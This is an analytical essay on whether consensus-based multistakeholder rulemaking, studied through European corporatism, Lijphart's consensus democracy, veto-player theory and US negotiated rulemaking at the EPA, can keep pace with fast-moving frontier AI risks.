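# Does consensus-based multistakeholder rulemaking suit fast-moving frontier AI risks?

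## What consensus-based rulemaking is, and what is claimed for it

Consensus-based rulemaking means seeking the agreement, or at least the acquiescence, of the main groups a rule affects, instead of relying on a bare majority or an official's decision. Several European democracies have long settled wages, pensions and labour law this way, and governments elsewhere have borrowed the method for environmental and safety rules. Its defenders usually concede that such rules take longer to agree, but argue that they last longer and that people obey them better.

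That trade between speed and durability now matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies, civil society groups and independent experts help write much of the detail, in a code of practice and in technical standards, while developers replace their leading models within months. If a rule takes two years to negotiate and the hazard appears in one, the rule's durability is little help. But it is far from clear that the talks must take two years, or that the resulting rules last. Political scientists have argued over both points for half a century, mostly in relation to wages and welfare.

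### Who takes part, and with what power

Most later writers on corporatism start from the definition in Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974). He defined it as a way of representing interests in which a limited number of organisations each speak for one category of people, such as employers or workers. Membership is compulsory, the organisations do not compete, and the state recognises or licenses each as the sole representative of its category. In return, each organisation accepts some control over its choice of leaders and the demands it makes. Schmitter meant this as an ideal type. Brazil and Portugal, both dictatorships when he wrote, came close to it, but he also found the broad pattern in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Austria.

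The democratic version is relevant here. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism*, describe how European states after 1945 let organised groups govern some of their own affairs and share in public policy, provided the groups accepted the primacy of parliament. In practice, a few large, recognised organisations, usually employers' associations and trade unions, negotiate policy with the government. Europeans call them the social partners, and a deal between them and the government is a tripartite agreement.

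Consociationalism, which grew out of a different problem, is power-sharing between the leaders of a divided society's religious, linguistic or ethnic communities. *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (Lijphart, 1998) lists four features that these settlements share: a government that includes all the important groups, as much autonomy for each group as possible, proportional representation and appointments, and a formal or informal minority veto on the most vital matters. Political leaders have repeatedly reinvented the arrangement, including in the Netherlands in 1917, Lebanon in 1943 and South Africa in 1994, mostly under great tension or the threat of violence.

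Lijphart's term "consensus democracy" is broader than corporatism. In *Patterns of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) contrasts the majoritarian view that government should follow the wishes of the majority when people disagree with the consensus view that it should follow those of "as many people as possible". He lists ten institutional differences between the two models, one of which is whether interest groups are corporatist or compete freely. Corporatism is therefore normally a component of consensus democracy, but a country can have consensus democracy without it. Before its 1994 reforms, Italy had party leaders who avoided confrontation and interest groups that competed freely. The word "consensus" is slightly misleading, because many of these countries have little of it, as critics objected and Lijphart agreed. He replied that the institutions exist to produce as much consensus as they can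 where it does not arise on its own.

A multistakeholder process is one in which companies, civil society, experts and governments all take part in shaping a rule, whether or not each can block it. In its open form, anyone may join and nobody can block. The closest concept in this literature is Schmitter's pluralism, in which an unspecified number of voluntary, competing groups press their views and none has a state licence to speak for its category. An employers' federation that signs a deal can commit thousands of firms, whereas someone who joins an open drafting group commits, at most, the organisation that sent them. Community leaders in a power-sharing state can stop a measure, but a member of an open drafting group can only argue against it or leave.

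Inclusion therefore comes in degrees, and people use words like "dialogue" and "stakeholder engagement" for all of them. The weakest is consultation, in which groups have a right to be heard before others decide. *Crisis corporatism 2.0?* (Meardi and Tassinari, 2022), a study of how Germany, Italy and France dealt with unions and employers during the COVID-19 pandemic, separates this sort of exchange, which has no tangible effect on policy, from substantive negotiation, in which the groups bargain over what the policy will be. A veto is stronger still, and a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a rule. A group can negotiate every line of a text without holding a veto if somebody else can make the decision if talks fail. The fallback rule, which applies in that case, therefore matters a good deal.

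### Slower, more durable, better obeyed

The case for "slower" rests on the cost of bargaining, and Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, give it a simple mathematical form. Suppose the parties' interests are unrelated to one another, policy options fall at random among them, and everyone must agree. One party makes a proposal that suits it. The chance that a second party also gains from it is one half, and every further party halves the chance again, so that with *n* parties it is

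$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

With three parties that is one in four, and with ten it is one in 512. Real negotiators do better because they redraft proposals and compensate those who would lose, but this takes time too. Finding a better deal requires everyone to be frank, yet each party gains by hiding how much it wants a deal, and trust builds slowly.

In Scharpf and Mohr's computer simulations, bargaining achieved fairly large gains with moderate effort when small coalitions worked out a solution among themselves and then had to win the agreement of everyone outside by avoiding harm to them or compensating them for it. Scharpf and Mohr also cite telecommunications research showing that committees agree on a standard relatively easily before the technology is released, but with extreme difficulty once rival products are on sale. The speed of consensus therefore depends on who drafts the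 rules and how early they start.

Consensus is usually said to make rules durable because the parties to a deal have no reason to undo it. If an opposition party helps write a pension law and later wins office, the law already contains what it bargained for. A related argument is that when governments hand rules over to industry or expert bodies, those rules are protected from the changing preferences of successive governments.

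A rule may last because its parties like it, or only because one of them can block its repeal. Scharpf and Mohr note that when outside circumstances make an existing rule worse, nobody in a pure veto system can adjust it as long as a single party is still better off with the old one. Scharpf (2000), in *Institutions in Comparative Policy Research*, gives the example of Germany, whose many vetoes favoured successful economic policy from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s, while Britain's single-party governments swung between stop and go policies. In the 1990s, when new conditions called for major changes, analysts blamed the same vetoes for German failures. Durability is therefore an asset only while a rule still fits the problem, which is hard to ensure when AI risks change quickly.

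Consensus-based rulemaking is claimed to improve compliance through two mechanisms, which are easily confused. The first is psychological. People are more likely to obey rules they helped to make, or at least rules that do not seem imposed by outsiders. Meardi and Tassinari call this the legitimation function of talks between governments, unions and employers, and think it has weakened as unions and employers' associations have lost members and prestige. The second is organisational. Streeck and Kenworthy explain that associations in corporatist systems take responsibility for their members' compliance, which spares the state some enforcement work. This requires an association with power over its members. An open process can at best draw on the psychological mechanism, so evidence of good compliance in Denmark or Austria does not automatically apply to it.

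### Three clocks, and other problems of measurement

Testing whether consensus-based rulemaking is slower requires separating three measures of speed. Time to agree is how long it takes to make a first rule, time to amend is how long it takes to change it, and time to act is how long it takes to use it once a hazard appears. These can differ widely. Parties that spend five years on a framework can include a fast revision procedure in it, or authorise an official to act the same day. A government with a safe majority can pass a statute in weeks and still be slow to act if the statute gives no agency emergency powers. Time to act matters most for a fast-moving hazard, but most of the theory about slow bargaining concerns time to agree.

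The time it takes to reach agreement depends on where you start and stop counting. Counting from the negotiators' first meeting leaves out the months spent choosing them and persuading them to come, and a count that ends at signature also omits the wait before anyone has to act on the agreement.

Durability is hard to measure, even though one can count the years until a government repeals a rule's main content, because a recent rule has not had time to fail and an old one may survive on paper only because nobody applies it. Compliance, which means that those bound by a rule do what it requires, is harder still to measure. Researchers often have to use proxies, such as whether companies signed up or whether anyone sued. A rule that asks for little will also score very well on compliance.

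The deeper problem is selection bias. Officials tend to send a subject to negotiation when agreement already looks likely, so negotiated rules may seem quick and popular because the subjects were easy. Selection can also have the opposite effect. Power-sharing constitutions mostly began in societies close to violence, so a simple comparison with calmer countries would make them look worse than they are.

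Comparing whole countries also makes it hard to isolate the effect of institutions. Scharpf argues that a government's response depends on the problem it faces and on what its leaders believe, as well as on its institutions. The second oil-price shock posed different problems for Norway, which exported oil, and for states that imported it. Britain in 1979 and New Zealand in 1984 changed course radically after a change of government and ideas, although their institutions had stayed the same. He therefore prefers close comparison of a few well-matched cases to regressions across many countries, though this leaves very few cases to draw on.

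### The shadow of hierarchy

When parties negotiate a rule, there is usually a government that could impose one instead. Political scientists call the effect of this possibility the "shadow of hierarchy". Kazama, a Japanese policy scholar, traces the phrase to Scharpf's work in the 1990s, where it describes the condition under which self-organised negotiation works.

The logic is easy to set out. Take a company that would prefer no rule at all. Let *d* be the cost to it of the rule on the negotiating table, *s* the cost of the statute that parliament might pass instead, and *q* the chance that parliament really would. Holding out costs the company *q* × *s* on average, so it does better to sign when

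$$d < q \times s$$

If *q* is zero, the company loses nothing by delaying. As *q* rises, it has more reason to settle quickly, before the legislature acts. Héritier and Lehmkuhl argue similarly in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* that firms' response to a legislative threat depends on how likely legislators are to carry it out, and in what form.

They also introduce European case studies in which the threat of legislation prompted the paper and PVC industries to regulate themselves. Getting firms to keep their promises also took at least a weak threat; monitoring by campaign groups was not enough. European-level talks between unions and employers depended strongly on the threat too, and were not very effective without it. These findings concern whether an industry acted and followed through, so they support the claim about speed only indirectly. They bear more directly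 on compliance, and suggest that some of the compliance credited to consensus comes from the threat behind it. The same may be true of durability, since a company that signed to avoid a statute has less reason to keep its word once the statute becomes unlikely.

The shadow also has limits. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize that the more technically complex a field is, the less a government can control those to whom it has handed the rulemaking. That would weaken the threat where officials most need outside expertise. In *Governance without a state* (2010), Börzel and Risse study places where the state is too weak to impose rules. They are somewhat more hopeful, arguing that researchers have overlooked other pressures that can have the same effect.

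### Katzenstein's small states

One body of research challenges the view that consensus-based rulemaking is slower. Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) examined seven small European countries: the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Austria, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. All were too dependent on trade to shut out foreign competition and too small to remake their industries by government plan. They prospered anyway, and Katzenstein credited their corporatist institutions with helping them respond quickly and flexibly to changes in world markets.

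The mechanism begins with a country's sense that it is vulnerable. Looking back on the book, Katzenstein (2003) stresses in *Small States and Small States Revisited* that this perception mattered more than economic openness as such. Countries that bitter domestic conflict had torn apart between the wars came out of depression and war with an ideology of social partnership. A few centralised organisations then struck bargains across many issues at once, often informally. Workers accepted open markets and industrial change, and the state compensated those who lost out. Small size also helped, since a host in the capital could invite all the important political players to one gathering. On this account, the organisations and the trust between them take time to build, but this happens only once, and they are already in place when later shocks come.

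Katzenstein's evidence is good on some points and thin on others. The small states did better than the large ones on 42 of 48 economic and social indicators a colleague had collected, though many of these measure welfare spending and equality, which not everyone would count as performance. The methodologists King, Keohane and Verba faulted the research design. Both business-led and labour-led corporatism adapted well, so it is impossible to tell from the seven cases which features helped them adapt. Katzenstein granted that adding countries such as Ireland, Finland or New Zealand would have strengthened that part of the argument. *The corporatist model and its value* (2013) suggests that the thesis may need revising because of Iceland, where the 2008 financial crisis brought economic and political chaos.

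Adjustment in this research also means changing economic policy over years, not responding to an emergency in days. Meardi and Tassinari point out that in the spring of 2020 governments had to take unprecedented decisions with no time for extensive consultation. Many still wanted the support of unions and employers, because a loss of legitimacy could quickly have led to disobedience or protest. Where channels for talks with these groups already existed, governments could in principle open them quickly and with little effort, but the earlier financial crisis suggests that they do so only when they want to.

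## Thirty-six democracies compared

Katzenstein's case rests on seven small European countries that all did well. The 2012 edition of Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy* compares thirty-six countries, each with at least a quarter of a million people and more than twenty years of democracy. They include Switzerland, Denmark, India, Botswana and Barbados, so the comparison can show whether consensus democracy also goes with better government outside the prosperous parts of Europe. Lijphart did not design it to test rulemaking, though, and it bears only indirectly on speed and durability.

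### How Lijphart scored the countries

Lijphart's ten institutional differences fall into two clusters that are only weakly correlated. The executives-parties dimension concerns how power is shared within the same institutions. It covers whether parties govern in coalition, how much power parliament has relative to the cabinet, how many parties there are, how closely seats follow votes, and whether interest groups are corporatist or compete freely. The federal-unitary dimension concerns how power is divided between separate bodies, such as regional governments, a second chamber, constitutional courts and an independent central bank, and how hard the constitution is to amend. Switzerland leans towards consensus on both dimensions and Britain towards majority rule on both. Israel has broad coalitions but few separate checks, and Canada has the reverse.

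For each dimension Lijphart put the five measures on a common scale, averaged them, and expressed the result in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the countries spread. He then estimated a regression for each outcome *y*:

$$y_i = a + b\,C_i + c\,H_i + d\,\log P_i + e_i$$

Here *C* is country *i*'s consensus score, *H* its score on the United Nations human development index, *P* its population and *e* the variation the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient *b* is the change in the outcome when the consensus score rises by one standard deviation, among countries of similar development and size. The average consensus democracy and the average majoritarian one are about two standard deviations apart, so the corresponding difference in the outcome is roughly twice *b*.

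The outcomes fill two chapters. *Effective Government and Policy-Making* (Lijphart, 2012) has seventeen measures of government performance and five of violence, for which he also controls for how divided the society is. Several come from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which pool expert ratings on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. *The Quality of Democracy and a “Kinder, Gentler” Democracy* (Lijphart, 2012) adds measures of representation, welfare, the environment, prisons and foreign aid. These are some of the results for the executives-parties dimension:

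| Outcome | Countries | Coefficient *b* | Approximate gap (2*b*) | Significance, one-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness, 1996–2009 | 36 | 0.123 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Regulatory quality, 1996–2009 | 36 | 0.066 | 0.13 | not significant |
| Rule of law, 1996–2009 | 36 | 0.152 | 0.30 | 5% |
| Control of corruption, 1996–2009 | 36 | 0.182 | 0.36 | 5% |
| Political stability, 1996–2009 | 34 | 0.189 | 0.38 | 1% |
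| Consumer price inflation, 1981–2009 (points a year) | 26 | −1.477 | −2.95 | 5% |
| Unemployment, 1981–2009 (points) | 20 | −1.792 | −3.58 | 5% |
| Unemployment, 1991–2009 (points) | 29 | −0.802 | −1.60 | not significant |
| Growth per head, 1991–2009 (points a year) | 31 | −0.151 | −0.30 | not significant |
| Environmental performance, 2010 (0 to 100) | 34 | 3.147 | 6.29 | 5% |
| Satisfaction with democracy, 1995–96 (points) | 17 | 6.537 | 13.07 | 10% |

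On the executives-parties dimension, consensus democracies did better than majoritarian ones on sixteen of the seventeen performance measures, and nine of those sixteen results were statistically significant. Lijphart still thinks it is debatable whether consensus democracies are generally better policymakers, and claims firmly only that majoritarian democracies are not better. When he repeated the analysis with the federal-unitary dimension, he considered the effects too weak to support a conclusion either way.

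That caution is justified. His one-tailed tests look for an effect only in the direction he expected. Only four of the nine results, all on inflation, would be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction and is harder to pass. Also, most of the majoritarian countries are Britain and its former colonies, while most of the consensus countries are in continental Europe. The regressions may therefore attribute to institutions some effects of history that development and population size do not capture.

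### Fast decisions and steady ones

Lijphart accepts that a government with a narrow majority may decide faster, but argues that fast decisions are not necessarily wise. He thinks the British poll tax, a local government tax of the 1980s, would probably never have passed if Britain had debated it more slowly. He also cites the political scientist S. E. Finer, who held that managing an economy takes a steady hand more than a strong one. When two parties alternate in office, each may reverse what the other did, whereas coalitions tend to stay near the centre. Lijphart also expects governments to carry out policies with broad support more successfully, and keep them on course for longer, than policies they impose on important groups.

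This last point is nearly the whole case for consensus-based rules, but Lijphart gives it as a reason to expect good results and does not test it. None of his measures records how long a government took to make a rule, how long the rule lasted or whether people obeyed it. Government effectiveness comes closest, since it includes how well governments implement policies and how credible their commitment to them is, but the experts' ratings blend this with the quality of public services and the civil service. Political stability refers to the risk that a government will be destabilised by violence or unconstitutional means, so a country can score well even if its parliament rewrites the pension law every few years. Rule of law covers courts, police, property rights and crime, which have some connection with compliance but little with whether firms follow a particular regulation.

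Regulatory quality, the ability to make and implement sound regulations that help the private sector develop, is the governance indicator closest to rulemaking, but it has the weakest link to consensus democracy. Inflation gives better, though indirect, support for the idea that consensus makes policy steadier, since keeping prices stable over three decades requires some consistency. Markus Crepaz and his collaborators, whose work Lijphart cites, likewise found that consensual institutions in rich countries went with lower inflation and unemployment but made no difference to growth.

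The environmental result is relevant here because governments often negotiate environmental rules with industry. The index combines twenty-five indicators, from air quality to fisheries and climate change, and consensus democracies scored about six points higher. The difference is only narrowly significant on the one-tailed test, and individual countries differ widely from the pattern. Belgium, a clear consensus democracy, scored 58.1, while Costa Rica, on the majoritarian side, scored 86.4. The consensus score also combines corporatism with coalitions, party systems and electoral rules, so the result cannot show whether negotiating with employers and unions helped.

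### Corporatism or coalitions?

Critics had long questioned whether corporatism belonged in the consensus score. They argued that coalition governments and proportional elections spread power among parties, whereas corporatism concentrates it in a few large associations. In *Patterns of democracy reconsidered*, Giuliani reran Lijphart's regressions with the same data and controls, but entered corporatism as a separate variable from the other four parts of the executives-parties score.

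Corporatism accounted for most of the effect. For government effectiveness, the coefficient on the four remaining institutions was −0.06 and not significant, while corporatism's was 0.23 and significant. For control of corruption, the figures were −0.06 and 0.31. Corporatism also accounted for the lower unemployment of 1991 to 2009. The other four institutions kept a marginal effect only on inflation. Taken at face value, these results would support negotiation with organised groups and weaken the case that coalition government by itself produces better policy.

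But the result depends heavily on the measure of corporatism, and researchers have devised more than forty. Lijphart used an index by Alan Siaroff. Giuliani tried five others, and none reproduced the positive effect on government effectiveness. With an index by Lucio Baccaro, which covers sixteen countries, the effect turned negative. The only finding that held up was that coalitions, multiparty systems and proportional elections mattered less than Lijphart had thought. Corporatism and the other four institutions correlate at about 0.70 across only thirty-six countries, so a regression is unlikely to separate their effects cleanly.

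Giuliani also suspected that corporatism works differently in different settings. In a model that accounted for how countries came to have their institutions, corporatism was associated with more effective government in consensus democracies. In majoritarian ones it made no significant difference to effectiveness and was associated with worse budget balances. If that is right, a majoritarian country that borrows tripartite bargaining may not get the Austrian or Danish results. The budget figures, however, come from twenty-three countries split into two groups, which is very little data for such a conclusion. When he compared combinations of conditions, he found several routes to effective government, including one for small countries with both corporatism and consensus institutions and another for large majoritarian countries such as Britain, France and the United States.

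### Trust, and voters outside the deal

Lijphart's figures on satisfaction with democracy could support the idea that people who feel included comply more readily, but they cover only seventeen countries in one survey and nineteen in the other, and he advises caution. *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* (Van der Meer and Kern, 2019) reviews two decades of research that followed the first edition of his book. Some studies find that consensus institutions raise satisfaction or trust, some find this only for certain measures, and others find no effect. Only two find an advantage for majoritarian systems. Surveys taken around national elections are the least likely to show a benefit, perhaps because elections improve voters' mood everywhere.

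Most of these studies compare countries that differ in many other ways, which makes New Zealand's switch to proportional representation in the 1990s especially useful. Voters there thought the political system more responsive in 1996, after the reform, than in 1993, but their trust in government did not change in the same way. Van der Meer and Kern conclude that any net effect is modest, particularly compared with the effect of honest and impartial government. None of this evidence measures compliance directly, but it gives little reason to think that consensus institutions make a whole population markedly more willing to comply.

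A more awkward objection comes from Lijphart's own earlier work. Andeweg (2001), in *Lijphart versus Lijphart*, recalls that in 1968 Lijphart had warned against cooperation among political leaders in societies that were no longer deeply divided. He feared that without real competition between the parties, voters would have no meaningful choice inside the system and would turn against it. By 1999 he was recommending consensus democracy to homogeneous countries as well. Andeweg agrees with Lijphart's earlier view. He argues that including every group matters most where religious or ethnic groups are far apart, but that where the main gap is between politicians and everyone else, voters need an opposition that has an interest in exposing what the government does.

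As evidence, Andeweg cited the populist right, which in the 1990s won an average of 22.0 percent of the vote in Austria, 20.9 percent in Italy and 9.7 percent in Belgium, all consensus democracies. It won nothing in Britain, Greece, Spain or Ireland. France and the Netherlands did not fit the pattern, with 14.2 percent in majoritarian France and only 1.8 percent in the consensual Netherlands. He thought the Dutch figure might be low because newcomers could enter parliament and government more easily there.

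Lijphart (2001), in *The Pros and Cons — But Mainly Pros*, conceded that consensus democracy has drawbacks but thought its advantages outweighed them. He answered that majoritarian elections often fail to remove governments that most voters disapprove of. He also argued that the populist vote was probably due more to proportional representation, which gives small parties a chance of seats, than to a lack of competition. He withdrew his 1968 prediction because the main parties still disagreed about many important policies.

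Later elections are evidence against both sides. The UK Independence Party won 12.6 percent of the vote in 2015, though almost no seats, so protest parties can grow without either proportional representation or a cartel of governing parties. The Dutch exception did not last, as the Freedom Party won 13.1 percent in 2017. Andeweg's worry still matters for durability, because a bargain among all the established parties is safe from each of them but not from a newcomer that attracts voters by having had no part in it.

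### Veto players and the fallback rule

Lijphart's regressions compare outcomes but don't explain how consensus would slow a rule down or keep it in place. The political scientist George Tsebelis offers an explanation in his veto-player theory, which holds that a rule changes only if every veto player prefers the new version to what it would get otherwise. Tsebelis distinguishes institutional veto players, which sit in different bodies, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition. In either case, the further apart their preferences are, the fewer changes all of them will accept. He calls the result policy stability.

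The theory is easiest to follow if a safety rule's strictness is a number on a line. Each player prefers the rule closest to their own ideal number, and changing the rule requires unanimity. If the current rule is 4 and two players want 3 and 5, the rule stays at 4, because any change would move it further from what at least one of them wants. Four players who want 1, 3, 5 and 7 cannot change it either, for the same reason.

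Now a new hazard appears, and everyone wants a rule 3 points stricter than before. The pair now want 6 and 8. The player that wants 6 will accept anything from 4 to 8, because no rule in that range is further from 6 than the current rule, 4. The other player accepts that whole range too, so they can agree on any rule in it. The four now want 4, 6, 8 and 10. Three of them would like a stricter rule, but the first already has the rule it wants and blocks any change.

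| Wishes | What applies without a deal | Rules everyone would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 4 | no change |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | no change |
| 6, 8 | 4 | 4 to 8 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | no change |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 12 | 8 to 12 |

In general, if the rule in force is *r* and the lowest wish *m* is above it, unanimous agreement is possible on anything from *r* to 2*m* − *r*. The formula depends only on the player who wants the least change. Removing the players wanting 6 and 8 from the group of four would change nothing, and adding ten more with wishes between 4 and 10 would not make the deadlock worse. This corrects Scharpf and Mohr's calculation, which assumed unrelated interests. When interests lie along one line, a wider spread of opinion makes agreement harder, but adding moderates does not.

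The severity of the hazard matters too. If it had raised everyone's preferred level by 4 instead of 3, the four players would have wanted 5, 7, 9 and 11 and could have agreed on anything up to 6. Requiring only three of the four votes would also have worked, because the players wanting 6, 8 and 10 could have adopted any rule between 4 and 8 over the first player's objection.

Another option is to keep unanimity but change the fallback rule. Suppose that if talks fail, the old rule lapses and a very strict one, 12, takes effect. The fallback is 8 points from what the player wanting 4 prefers, so that player will accept anything below 12. It is only 2 points from what the player wanting 10 prefers, so that player will refuse anything under 8. All four can therefore agree on anything between 8 and 12, but since they all prefer 10 to anything higher, they will bargain over 8 to 10. This shifts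 leverage from the player happiest with the old rule to the one happiest with the fallback.

Even an uncertain fallback has some force. If the four think failure is equally likely to bring 12 or leave the rule at 4, and they judge by the average distance from what they want, each expects to end up 4 points away. They can then agree on anything between 6 and 8. This is a numerical example of the shadow of hierarchy. Once the hazard has arrived, however, the player wanting 4 will veto any proposal to make 12 the fallback. Either the parties must have settled the fallback beforehand, when they could not tell who would gain from it, or somebody with authority over them must impose it.

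The model leaves out much of what real negotiators do, including side payments. If the rule moves from 4 to 6, the first player loses 2 points and each of the other three gains 2. The three could compensate the first player, with money or a concession on another subject, to get its consent and still come out ahead. The model also leaves out persuasion, because the players' wishes are fixed. Evidence that raised the first player's wish from 4 to 5 would make every rule between 4 and 6 possible.

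The model also leaves out time, so it shows whether a rule acceptable to everyone exists, but not how long the players will take to find it or what happens in the meantime. The two players who want 6 and 8 both prefer 6 to anything lower, so both would gain by moving there immediately. But they may spend a year arguing over whether to go to 7 while the rule stays at 4.

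## Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

The United States offers a more direct test than comparisons between countries, because the same federal agencies have made some rules by committee consensus and others by the ordinary procedure, known as notice and comment. Under that procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which people can challenge in court. Negotiated rulemaking adds an earlier stage in which a committee of affected groups tries to agree on the text of the proposal. Philip Harter, a lawyer, set out the design in a 1982 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration was the first agency to try it, in 1983, on pilots' flight and rest times, and Congress gave it a firm legal basis in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990.

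### From public notice to draft rule

Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act, the head of the agency must first decide that negotiation is in the public interest. Factors to consider include whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests, whether a balanced committee is likely to agree within a fixed time, and whether the talks would unreasonably delay the rule. The agency can use a convener to identify the affected groups and advise on whether to go ahead. It then publishes a notice that names the subject, the interests at stake, the proposed members and a target date. Anyone who thinks none of the proposed members represents them has 30 days to comment or apply for a seat. A committee normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency, and a neutral facilitator usually chairs it.

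According to Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997), consensus in negotiated rulemaking means the agreement of every committee member, or any lower threshold that the members unanimously accept. If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a draft rule, which the agency typically publishes as its own proposal. Otherwise, the committee may report the points on which it did agree, and the agency can write the proposal itself. Even a unanimous draft is not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), the agency may publish something different or nothing, and members may oppose the rule they helped write.

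Each member can therefore usually block the committee's text, but no outside group can block the rule. If the talks fail, the fallback is whatever the agency would have done alone. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), Harter's design put an agency representative at the table who could explain what that would probably be. This fallback gives the agency a good deal of leverage, provided it has a firm view of its own and the staff to write the rule.

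The courts have protected this arrangement. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, describe a 1996 case in which companies that service student loans relied on an Education Department official's promise to follow the committee's consensus unless there were compelling reasons not to. Judge Richard Posner held that the promise was unenforceable because the Act created only a consultation before notice and comment. He also thought the promise sounded like an abdication of authority to the regulated industry.

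### Was it faster?

Coglianese searched the government's official journal and found 67 negotiated rulemakings that agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had completed 35 of them, abandoned 13 and still had 19 under way. He measured duration from the notice that an agency intended to form a committee to the publication of the final rule. The 35 completed rulemakings took an average of 835 days and a median of 651. They ranged from 179 days, for a rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River, to 2,528 days, for a rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, in which one of the parties walked out of the talks.

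To judge whether that was slow, he compared it with ordinary rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated more rules than any other agency. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had already compared four negotiated EPA rules with the agency's more substantial rules of the late 1980s, and found that the negotiated rules took eleven months less on average. Supporters of negotiated rulemaking cited this finding widely. Kerwin and Furlong measured from the date a rule entered the EPA's internal tracking system, which for the four negotiated rules was more than four months before the public notice.

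| EPA rules | Clock starts | Mean days | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial rules begun 1986–1989 | internal system | 1,108 | 872 |
| Four negotiated rules | internal system | 778 | 868 |
| The same four | public notice | 647 | not given |
| All twelve completed negotiated rules | public notice | 1,013 | 777 |
| The twelve plus three unfinished ones | public notice | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The twelve negotiated rules took 95 fewer days on average than the ordinary ones, but the whole difference could be because they were timed from a later starting point. The last row treats the unfinished negotiated rules as if the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996. This seems a little unfair to negotiated rulemaking, since the average for ordinary rules appears to cover only finished rules.

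Harter replied that Coglianese had got the start and end dates wrong and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises his case that using consistent dates and excluding abandoned talks would show that negotiation cut the EPA's rulemaking time by about 32 percent. Harter also argued that outside events caused some delays. While the EPA was finishing a negotiated rule on leaks from chemical equipment, Congress amended the Clean Air Act, and the agency folded the rule into a much larger one. Coglianese answered that new legislation delays ordinary rules too.

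The average covers only twelve rules, so one or two can change it substantially. Leaving out the two slowest, the farmworker and equipment-leak rules, would lower it from 1,013 days to 781, almost 30 percent below the figure for ordinary rules. But excluding them would require a reason other than how long they took. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese accused Harter of disregarding basic standards of empirical research. Schuck and Kochevar find that Harter's objections mostly concern particular cases and do not thoroughly refute the original study, though they think the study's samples may be too small to support firm conclusions.

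Negotiation seems to have made little difference to how long the EPA took to agree on a rule. This is disappointing for its American supporters, who promised speed, but it is also evidence against the usual assumption that consensus is slow. The main drawback was the effort required, since EPA managers spent far more time on a negotiated rule than they ordinarily would on a single rule.

Tight deadlines made negotiated rulemaking harder. In its review of regulation, the Clinton administration favoured negotiation but warned Congress that deadlines shorter than two years might rule it out. The Food and Drug Administration decided against negotiating its food-labelling rules because the statute left too little time. Still, the EPA completed its negotiated rule on asbestos in schools in 290 days.

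### Who went to court

Supporters had also promised fewer lawsuits. Officials repeatedly told Congress that about 80 percent of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. The EPA's litigation records for 1987 to 1991 showed a rate of 26 percent. For significant rules under two major statutes, on air pollution and waste, the rate from 1980 to 1991 was 35 percent. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court.

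Twelve rules is a small sample. If negotiated rules attracted lawsuits at the same 35 percent rate as other significant rules, six or more of the twelve would end up in court by chance about one time in five. The figures therefore don't show that negotiation provokes lawsuits, but they are strong evidence against the claim that it nearly eliminates them.

Some of the challengers had taken part in the talks. An asbestos industry association signed a limited consensus statement on the schools rule and then sued over the final version. The American Petroleum Institute, which sat on the committee for cleaner-burning petrol, and Texaco both went to court within ten days of the final rule. Harter replied that none of the challenged rules matched what the negotiators had proposed, so the EPA's departures from the deal, or matters outside it, may have caused the suits. That explanation fits the drinking-water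 case, in which a water suppliers' association complained about monitoring requirements that had not been in the proposed rule. It doesn't fit the rule on wood furniture coatings. The negotiators had agreed to list certain chemicals as of potential concern, and three chemical trade associations with no seat on the committee sued over the list.

The petrol rule also shows that an early agreement does not always keep a rule's text stable. The EPA revised the rule to settle with the oil companies, and changed it again after Venezuela and Brazil persuaded the World Trade Organization that it discriminated against foreign refiners. None of the studies compared how long negotiated and ordinary rules last.

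### What the participants thought

Freeman and Langbein argue that speed and litigation were never the most important tests of negotiated rulemaking. They draw on a two-phase study by Kerwin and Langbein, which began with telephone interviews of just over 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations. Interviewers asked open-ended questions about why people had joined, how they settled conflicts, what they had learned and how satisfied they were. Participants also gave ratings from −5 (the rule could not be worse) to +5 (it could not be better). The average overall evaluation was 2.1, and 79 percent of answers were positive. Two-thirds thought their contribution had a major or moderate effect on the outcome.

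Participants reported learning a great deal, mainly from each other. They named fellow negotiators as a source of learning almost four times as often as they named the EPA, and they most often learned about other parties' positions and the reasons behind them. This supports the argument that face-to-face bargaining brings out information that written comments don't.

The second phase added participants in ordinary EPA rulemakings. The negotiators were more satisfied than these participants, reported more learning and thought better of the rules, while the agency seemed about equally responsive to outside groups under both procedures. Freeman and Langbein call the result a legitimacy benefit, meaning that the rule was more acceptable to those involved in developing it. The benefit remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person's organisation gained from the rule. This is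 narrower than legitimacy with the public, and it is little evidence of whether the rule was acceptable to the tank-truck companies or chemical firms that had no seat in the negotiations.

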